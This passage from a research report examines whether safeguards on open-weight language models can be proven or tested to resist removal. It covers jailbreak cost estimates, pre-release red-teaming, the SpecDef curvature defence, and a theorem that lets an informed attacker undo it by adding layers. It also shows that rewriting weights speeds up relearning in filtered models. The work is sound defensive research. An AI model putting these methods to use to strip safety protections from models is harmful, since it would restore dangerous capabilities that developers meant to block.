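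This is a lower bound only for an attacker who picks from the same collection at random. On the two weaker models, the expert's choices succeeded 12 and 26 times as often as random ones. The study also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which can work especially well against the strongest defences. Timm and colleagues say that their cost estimates assume the attacker has their tools, and that for other attackers the figures are more useful for comparing models than as absolute prices. Under different assumptions about screening, the typical cost for Gemini ranged from $285 to $3,300, but the ranking of the models stayed the same.

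The automated graders are another source of error. They missed 24 per cent of the jailbreaks that human reviewers judged successful and counted 2 per cent of the failed attempts as successes. A missed success is recorded as a failed attack, which makes the safeguard look stronger than it is, so researchers who claim a safeguard is durable should report how often their graders miss successful attacks.

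Anyone applying this method to open weights would have to sample from a far larger set of attacks, including ones designed by studying the weights. The minimum removal cost would hold only for that set. It would still be more informative than saying that a model "passed" its tests, because readers could see how much the testers had tried.

### Testing before release

All the outside tests of open models described so far took place after the weights were public, when it was too late to fix a fault. Testing before release requires somebody to create the dangerous version of a model to find out whether others could.

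The developer can test the claim privately, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues never released the altered versions of the model and only outlined their methods, judging that the benefits of openness outweighed the little help the outline would give an attacker. A developer's own staff are likely to be the strongest testers because they know the model and have its training software. But they work for the company that wants to release the model, and readers can't repeat an experiment from an outline.

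Tse and colleagues call for audits with full access to the weights and internal states, because tampering changes those directly. They also describe four types of attacker that a developer should consider, from ordinary users with ready-made tools to groups with resources comparable to the developer's own. A small audit firm can easily imitate the ordinary user, but can imitate the richest group only if somebody pays for the computing. Each firm that receives a copy of the weights is another place they could leak from. Having the firms work on the developer's machines reduces that risk but lets the developer watch the tests.

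A more limited alternative is a fine-tuning service, which lets customers train the model on the developer's servers without receiving the weights. Casper and colleagues note that a developer who offers this as a step towards open release would usually not want to restrict the training data, since the aim is to see how people would misuse the model. The service would provide some evidence about fine-tuning with real users' data, but none about attacks that edit weights or activations.

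Testers can also substitute a harmless subject for the dangerous one. *Immunization* recommends toy domains that only simulate harm, and private datasets where real examples are necessary. Other researchers have used medicine and the programming language Perl as substitutes. Anyone can then repeat the test and publish every detail, though a safeguard that holds for Perl may not hold for biological weapons. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the full test on a harmless subject and have a few vetted teams check privately whether the dangerous one gives similar results. Timm and colleagues took a similar approach with their jailbreaks. They published the results without the operational details and offered the full report to governments, AI developers and established security researchers.

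The tests should use the exact file the developer intends to publish. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss. The difference between that version and the published one probably matters little for measuring the model's abilities, but it could matter for durability, which can depend on the exact weights. Tse and colleagues recommend testing again after any material change to the training data, the later training or the model's tools.

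If an attack succeeds at this stage, the developer can still repair the model. But a developer who keeps blocking the attacks that the same testers find may end up with a safeguard that stops only those testers' methods. It would help to keep one team away from the model until the weights are final, and to publish that team's result whatever it is.

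## Proving a minimum removal cost

A mathematical proof could establish a lower bound that testing cannot, because it would cover a whole class of attacks, including ones nobody has tried. Existing proofs deal with fine-tuning and measure the attacker's effort in training steps. Much of this work comes from Domenic Rosati of Dalhousie University and his colleagues, whose results are, on balance, discouraging for developers.

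### Recovery time and certificates

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, from October 2026, Rosati and colleagues define what such a proof would have to show. An attacker starts with the released weights θ₀ and fine-tunes them on harmful examples, which gives the weights θₜ after t steps. The harmful loss L measures how far the model's answers are from the ones the attacker wants, so it falls as the attack succeeds. Recovery time is the first step at which this loss reaches a set level ε:

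τ(θ₀; A) = min { t : E[L(θₜ)] ≤ ε }

A is the attack, which includes the choice of weights to train, the training algorithm and the step size. E is the average over random factors, such as the order of the examples. If the loss never falls to ε, the recovery time is infinite.

A certificate is a number B, calculated from some property of the released model, that satisfies

B ≤ τ(θ₀; A) for every attack A in a named class

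The released model starts with a loss above ε, so every attack needs at least one step, and a certificate that guarantees only one step is worthless. The size of the class of training algorithms covered matters as much as the size of B. A certificate that covers a single algorithm with fixed settings may be easy to prove, but an attacker can get around it by changing the settings.

### Why sharp curvature slows training

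To calculate B, a developer needs some property of the model that controls how fast anyone can fine-tune it. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, published in February 2026, Rosati and colleagues consider three candidates. A developer could try to leave the model in a dead end, a point from which ordinary training cannot reduce the harmful loss. Dead ends are rare in deep networks and computationally intractable to find, and an attacker can escape them by adding noise to the training. The developer could instead move the weights further from any harmful version of the model, but this has not worked well either, because a pretrained model is already close to good solutions for most tasks. Rosati and colleagues pursue the third candidate, curvature.

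A one-weight example shows what curvature does. Suppose the loss is ½cx², where x is the weight, 0 is its ideal value and c is the curvature. A training step of size η changes x to

x − ηcx = (1 − ηc)x

If the step size η times the curvature c is greater than 2, x gets larger at every step and training diverges. The attacker can therefore use any step size below 2 when the curvature is 1, but must stay below 0.000002 when the curvature is one million.

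Small steps slow training because the simplest training algorithms apply one step size to every weight. If this were the only weight, a step size of 1/c would take x to 0 in one step. But at a step size of one millionth, a second weight with a curvature of 1 covers only a millionth of its remaining distance at each step, and takes about 690,000 steps to get halfway. Rounding in the computer can also erase very small steps.

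For a method called Nesterov acceleration, which has the best guarantee of any algorithm that uses only slopes, the number of steps that is certain to be enough on a bowl-shaped loss is about

√(2Ld² ÷ ε) − 1

where L is the sharpest curvature, d is the distance to the ideal weights and ε is here the acceptable remaining error. If d is 1 and ε is 0.01, the formula gives 14 steps for a curvature of 1 and about 1,400 for a curvature of 10,000.

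Like the earlier formula with the condition number, however, this one gives only an upper bound on training time, and a certificate needs a lower bound. Nguyen and colleagues, who developed BECON, also argue that sharpening the curvature does not scale to large models, because estimating the curvature takes too much computation.

### How SpecDef works

SpecDef, short for Spectral Deformation, avoids that computation by using only the weights. Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, which stretches the input more in some directions than in others, by amounts called the matrix's singular values. Rosati and colleagues prove that the sharpest curvature of the loss is at least as large as a product of several factors, including the largest singular value of a chosen layer. As long as the other factors are not close to zero, increasing that singular value makes the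 loss sharper.

The method has three steps, which the developer carries out once before release:

1. Choose a few layers.
2. Multiply the largest singular values of each one by a large number α.
3. Next to each chosen layer, insert a new layer that shrinks the same directions by the same factor.

The new layers cancel the extra stretching, so the model gives the same answers. Suppose a tiny model multiplies its input by two weights, a and b, both equal to 1. Changing a to 1,000 and b to 0.001 leaves their product, and therefore every output, unchanged. But with a squared error, the curvature of the loss in the direction of b is proportional to a², so it increases by a factor of one million.

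Treating ten layers of gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open models, took less than 15 seconds. The treatment also preserved ordinary abilities. In a test with multipliers of up to one billion, scores on five multiple-choice benchmarks changed by at most one point.

The two main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B. In one, the attacker retrained a model that had gone through unlearning on weapons-related biology. In the other, the attacker trained the ordinary model to give harmful answers. Rosati and colleagues applied the defence to five layers and ran each attack three times at each of five learning rates. They stopped a run when its score passed 60 per cent or when the model broke, which they defined as a doubling of its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text. The table gives average final scores at the lowest learning rate, where the defence performed worst.

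| Multiplier α | Relearning biology | Harmful answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62%, no run broke the model | 62%, no run broke the model |
| 1,000 | 42%, at least one did | 67%, at least one did |
| 10,000 | 20%, all did | 62%, at least one did |
| 1,000,000 | 22%, all did | 4%, all did |

At a high enough multiplier, SpecDef outperformed all ten earlier defences that the same team tested. Trying to train the protected model breaks it, so the attacker ends up with a useless model instead of a harmful one. This counts as success by the standard Henderson and colleagues set for self-destructing models.

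A multiplier that is too small can help the attacker, though. At the lowest learning rate, the attack that trained for harmful answers took an average of 293 steps without SpecDef and 33 with a multiplier of 1,000. Popular training algorithms adapt their step sizes, and a moderately sharper loss gives them steeper slopes to follow.

The same pattern appeared on gpt-oss-20b, where the attacker trained only a small set of added weights. The undefended model reached the target score in 193 to 580 steps, depending on the learning rate. At a multiplier of 1,000, the defence failed at the lowest learning rate. At 10,000, every run broke the model within about ten steps.

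Three training algorithms that account for curvature did not overcome SpecDef. Even Muon, the most successful, left the 8-billion-parameter model broken at a multiplier of 100,000. SpecDef also withstood an attack on an image generator whose developers had removed its ability to produce nudity. After the attack, a detector found no nudity in the generator's pictures, compared with 128 instances for a generator protected by IMMA and 311 for an unprotected one. However, a generator that no longer worked would also have produced none.

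These results come from tests and have the usual limits of tests. Rosati and colleagues prove only that the loss becomes sharper, which slows attackers who fine-tune the weights without first modifying them. The researchers acknowledge that SpecDef does not hide the layers it adds, so an informed attacker could reverse it.

### What an informed attacker can undo

Hiding the change better would not solve the problem, because the same paper proves a limit on every defence of this kind. The proof has two parts. The first shows that only the weight matrices can make the loss sharper without limit. It assumes that the inputs have a maximum size and that the network's other components, such as its activation functions, do not greatly amplify what passes through them. The second part gives the cost of undoing the defence. If a network has n layers and its largest singular value is M, an attacker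 can bring that value down to

M^(1/k)

by adding at most (k − 1) × n layers, for any whole number k of two or more. The attacker has to know what kind of defence the developer used, but needs no secret information.

For a network of 30 layers with a largest singular value of one million, the theorem gives these figures.

| k | Largest singular value afterwards | Extra layers, at most |
| --- | --- | --- |
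| 2 | 1,000 | 30 |
| 3 | 100 | 60 |
| 6 | 10 | 150 |

The model's size and the cost of each training step both grow in proportion to k. If k is 6 and the attack takes as many steps as it would have without the defence, an attack that would have cost $25 costs about $150. This is an upper limit, since an attacker might only have to extend the few layers that the developer treated.

A stronger setting helps the developer very little. If the developer raises M from one million to one trillion, the attacker needs a k of 12 instead of 6 to get down to 10, which roughly doubles the attacker's work. The developer has to square M to achieve this, whereas an encryption key needs only one extra bit for the same effect.

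Rosati and colleagues also tried the attack on the unlearned 8-billion-parameter model. They defended only one layer because they were short of computing power. The model recovered its biology score only after they had added enough parameters, and then within a few steps. The number of parameters needed rose in line with the theorem.

They conclude that the limit applies to any safeguard that works by slowing convergence, the process by which training approaches a solution. The theorem assumes that these safeguards raise singular values, and they know of no other way to slow convergence without bound. They expect a safeguard that flattens the loss, leaving the attacker with little sense of direction, to be even easier to defeat, because a flat loss allows larger steps. BECON, which combines sharp and flat regions, did fail much sooner when the attacker used a higher learning rate. To get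 past the limit, a developer would need a defence that does more than slow training.

### A guarantee for particular kinds of data

SpecDef also hinders legitimate users because it slows all fine-tuning alike. A hospital that tried to train a protected model on medical notes would break the model too. SpecDef therefore fails the trainability condition in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*. In February, Rosati and colleagues left the problem of slowing only certain kinds of training for later work.

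In July 2026, Rosati, Dadsetan and colleagues followed this up with *Distribution-specific curvature control with finite-sample guarantees for open-weight safety*. A distribution here is a kind of data, such as questions about weapons-related biology, and distribution-specific control means sharpening the loss specifically for that data. A finite-sample guarantee holds with the limited number of examples that any developer has.

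The October paper describes the July work and SpecDef as changing the curvature without changing the model's outputs, with guarantees about training speed "under specified attack assumptions". The guarantees therefore set no minimum removal cost for an attacker who violates those assumptions. The February theorem suggests that the most important assumption is that the attacker won't restructure the network before training it. If the attacker can, a guarantee about the released version's curvature no longer applies unless the proof also covers the restructured versions. The July method could still be worth having against accidents, because it is meant to interfere less with the hospital's work.

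### Can missing information guarantee slow recovery?

Data filtering seems to offer another way to certify a minimum removal cost, since one might expect an attacker to always need a long time to teach a model dangerous material it has never seen. Rosati and colleagues tested this idea mathematically using mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one variable from another and is zero when the two are independent.

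For filtering, the measure is how much information the weights reveal about a harmful dataset. For unlearning, it is how much information the model's internal activity reveals about the right answers to harmful questions. If zero information guaranteed a long recovery time in either case, a developer could use that result as a certificate of tamper resistance.

A model with one parameter shows that it does not. The input X is either −1 or +1, with equal probability, and the right answer is X. The model outputs aX, where a is its parameter, and the developer releases it with a = 0. It then always outputs 0, so its output contains no information about the right answer.

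The attacker now trains it on any number of correct examples. Because X² is always 1, the squared-error loss is

½(aX − X)² = ½(a − 1)²

The slope of this loss at a = 0 is −1. One training step of size 1 therefore changes a to

0 − 1 × (−1) = 1

and the model is now right every time. Its recovery time is one step. Any certificate based only on zero information has to hold for this model as well as for all others, so it can never promise more than one step, which every attack needs anyway.

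In this example, the input already contains everything needed for the task and lacks only a connection to the output. Something similar can happen in a real model. A large language model trained without any weapons-related biology can still use ordinary biology, read scientific English and follow a procedure, and these abilities make the missing subject quick to learn.

Recovery can also be slow even when the model still has the information. In another of the paper's examples, the model is a single number that starts at 0 and is trained on one harmful example, labelled +1 or −1, and several safe ones labelled 0. Suppose each training step moves the number nine-tenths of the way to the label. If the harmful example comes last, the number ends at 0.9 or −0.9. If nine safe examples follow it, the number ends less than a billionth away from 0, but its sign still reveals the harmful label. An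 attacker whose steps each cover a tenth of the remaining distance needs three steps to get within 0.08 of the harmful label in the first case and 24 in the second, although both models contain the same information about the harmful example.

### One model, many recovery times

Information fails as a certificate partly because it depends only on what a model does, while training speed also depends on how the developer has parameterized the model. For example, in a slightly larger toy model with output abX, if a is 0, the output is 0 for every value of b.

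| Released weights | Output at release | After one training step of size 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a = 0, b = 1 | 0 | Right every time |
| a = 0, b = 0.1 | 0 | 1 per cent of the way there |
| a = 0, b = 0 | 0 | No change, and training never makes any |

All three versions give users the same outputs, but the first recovers in one step and the last never recovers through ordinary training. The slow versions seem resistant only because of how the model is written, so an attacker can replace b with 1 before starting, which takes no effort and changes no output.

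If a developer's certificate depends only on what the model does, it gives the same number for every way of writing the model. That number must therefore satisfy

B ≤ min τ(θ′; A), taken over all equivalent versions θ′

so it can be no larger than the recovery time of the fastest version. This would still be useful if even the fastest version were slow, but nobody has shown that removing information makes it slow.

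The effect also appears in language models. Rosati and colleagues attached a small trainable part to Pythia-160M, a research model, and set it to contain no information about how to sort news articles by subject. They prepared 14 versions with identical outputs but different internal scales. At full scale, the typical run learned the task in one step. At one-fiftieth of that scale, it took about 300 steps, and at slightly smaller scales, none of five runs succeeded within 500 steps. A developer could truthfully report that such a model had resisted 500 steps of training, even though an attacker could restore the original speed exactly at any scale above zero by choosing a larger step size.

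Their test of unlearning used BERT-tiny, a miniature language model that Henderson and colleagues had also used. After unlearning, the model could barely tell two categories of news apart, and one run of fine-tuning took 280 steps to restore the ability. When they rewrote the same model without changing its outputs or the information it held, recovery took 25 steps. They made this comparison only once, so the size of the speed-up is uncertain.

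### Retesting the filtered models

For the October paper's most important test, Rosati and colleagues used the strictly filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance*. They also made a faster-training version of the filtered model and a slower-training version of the unfiltered one by rewriting the weights. This took a single pass over part of the model, needed no data or training, and left the outputs unchanged apart from rounding.

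They fine-tuned all four versions on 1,173 multiple-choice questions about weapons-related biology and kept another 100 questions for testing. They made three runs per version, changing only the order of the questions. Each run went through the training questions once, in 293 updates.

| Version | Updates to reach 60% on the training questions (median) | Final score, training questions | Final score, unseen questions |
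| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered, as released | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, as released | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to train faster | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to train more slowly | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

As released, the filtered model learned more slowly and ended about 15 points behind on unseen questions. Rewriting it removed the gap on the training questions and more than half of the gap on the unseen ones. The slowed unfiltered model looked more resistant than the filtered model, even though it had seen all the dangerous material in pretraining.

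Rosati and colleagues claim, based on this test, that the original result was an artefact, but a test of 293 updates can't support a claim that strong. The original study ran attacks of up to 10,000 steps and trained on scientific papers, whereas this test used one training algorithm and trained on quiz questions. Much of a model's improvement on questions it trains on may be memorization.

The numbers are also rough. Final scores typically varied by two to eight points between runs. The test had only 100 unseen questions, so a score near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about ten points either way. The researchers checked progress every 25 updates, so 125 and 150 updates are only one check apart.

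The comparison also lacks a sped-up version of the unfiltered model. A certificate has to hold for the fastest version of a model, so a fair test of filtering would compare the fastest filtered version with the fastest unfiltered one. Rosati and colleagues tested the unfiltered model only as released and slowed down. If a sped-up version recovered in 50 updates, filtering would still have given the developer some time.

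The retest does show that a developer cannot take slow recovery as proof that the knowledge is missing, or rely on missing knowledge to keep recovery slow. Elsewhere in the paper, Rosati and colleagues limit this conclusion to these runs and this budget. They accept that filtering and unlearning can slow an attack, and object only to treating either as a guarantee. The retest also does not affect the cost of accurate training material, which O'Brien and colleagues expected to be the attacker's main expense.

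### What a working certificate would need

A real certificate has to limit how much progress the attacker can make. In the simplest case, if no training step can reduce the harmful loss by more than δ, then

recovery time ≥ (starting loss − ε) ÷ δ

With a starting loss of 3, a target of 1 and a maximum improvement δ of 0.001 per step, the attacker needs at least 2,000 steps. Proving that δ is small is hard because the bound has to hold at every point the attacker might reach, for every step size and every way of writing the weights.

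Rosati and colleagues instead prove a maximum recovery time, which holds when a model's outputs respond strongly enough to changes in its weights throughout the attack. They point out that measuring this responsiveness at release would not be enough for a certificate, because it changes as the model trains. They leave open what can be proved about attacks whose progress does not depend on how the developer wrote the weights, such as the natural gradient method. A minimum proved against these attacks could not be merely a product of how the weights were written.

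If somebody proved a minimum number of steps, a developer would still have to convert it into a cost. At $25 for 10,000 steps, the earlier estimate for *Deep Ignorance*, each step costs a quarter of a cent. A certificate would have to guarantee almost 11 million steps to reach the $27,000 barrier against a lone professional. The attacker could also make each step cheaper by processing less text, unless the certificate fixed the amount of text per step.

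A count of training steps leaves out the attacker's preparation, which has to be estimated separately. Rewriting the weights takes no training steps, and the attack in the February theorem keeps the number of steps low but makes each one take more compute. A proof about steps also leaves out the cost of accurate material, which might raise the true cost well above the certified one.

More seriously for the developer, the proof covers only fine-tuning. If F is the certified cost of fine-tuning, then

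removal cost ≥ min(F, cheapest attack of any other kind)

A developer might certify that removing a safeguard by fine-tuning costs at least $1 million, but an attacker could still remove it with a $25 edit of the weights or by changing the activations. The developer would have to rely on testing for those attacks. The certificate would still help, because testers could spend their budget on attacks other than fine-tuning.

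### The unproved assumptions behind encryption

Most encryption has no proof of security in this sense, so it may seem unreasonable to demand one from the makers of safeguards. The widely used RSA system relies on it being hard to recover two large prime numbers from their product, but nobody has proved that it is. The ciphers that protect stored files have no absolute proof either. Proving them secure would also prove P ≠ NP, a conjecture which implies that some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check. One exception is the one-time pad, which is provably unbreakable, but its key must be random, as long as the message and never reused.

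Cryptographers can often prove a reduction, which shows that anyone who broke a particular system could also solve a named mathematical problem that experts believe to be hard. The case for the system's security then depends entirely on that belief. Experts are confident in it because many people have tried to solve the problem and failed, and that confidence disappears when somebody succeeds. Cryptography therefore also relies on failed attacks, but they are concentrated on a few problems that thousands of systems share.

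No proof, including those by Rosati and colleagues, shows that removing a safeguard from open weights is at least as hard as solving a problem that researchers have long failed to solve. Each new defence relies on its own implicit assumption, usually that attackers will train in a certain way. Researchers often have only months to test that assumption before the developer moves on to another defence.

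Fine-tuning is also a poor candidate for a cryptographic-style proof of hardness. A key with 127 of its 128 bits right still produces nonsense, so someone searching for it can't tell when they are close. An attacker who fine-tunes a model gets feedback at every step, because the loss shows which way to adjust the weights and how much the last step helped. The attacker may not need to remove the safeguard completely, since a model that has recovered most of a dangerous skill may already be useful enough. Anyone proposing a hardness assumption for safeguards would have to explain why this feedback stops working on harmful data but still works when a hospital fine-tunes the model on its own data.
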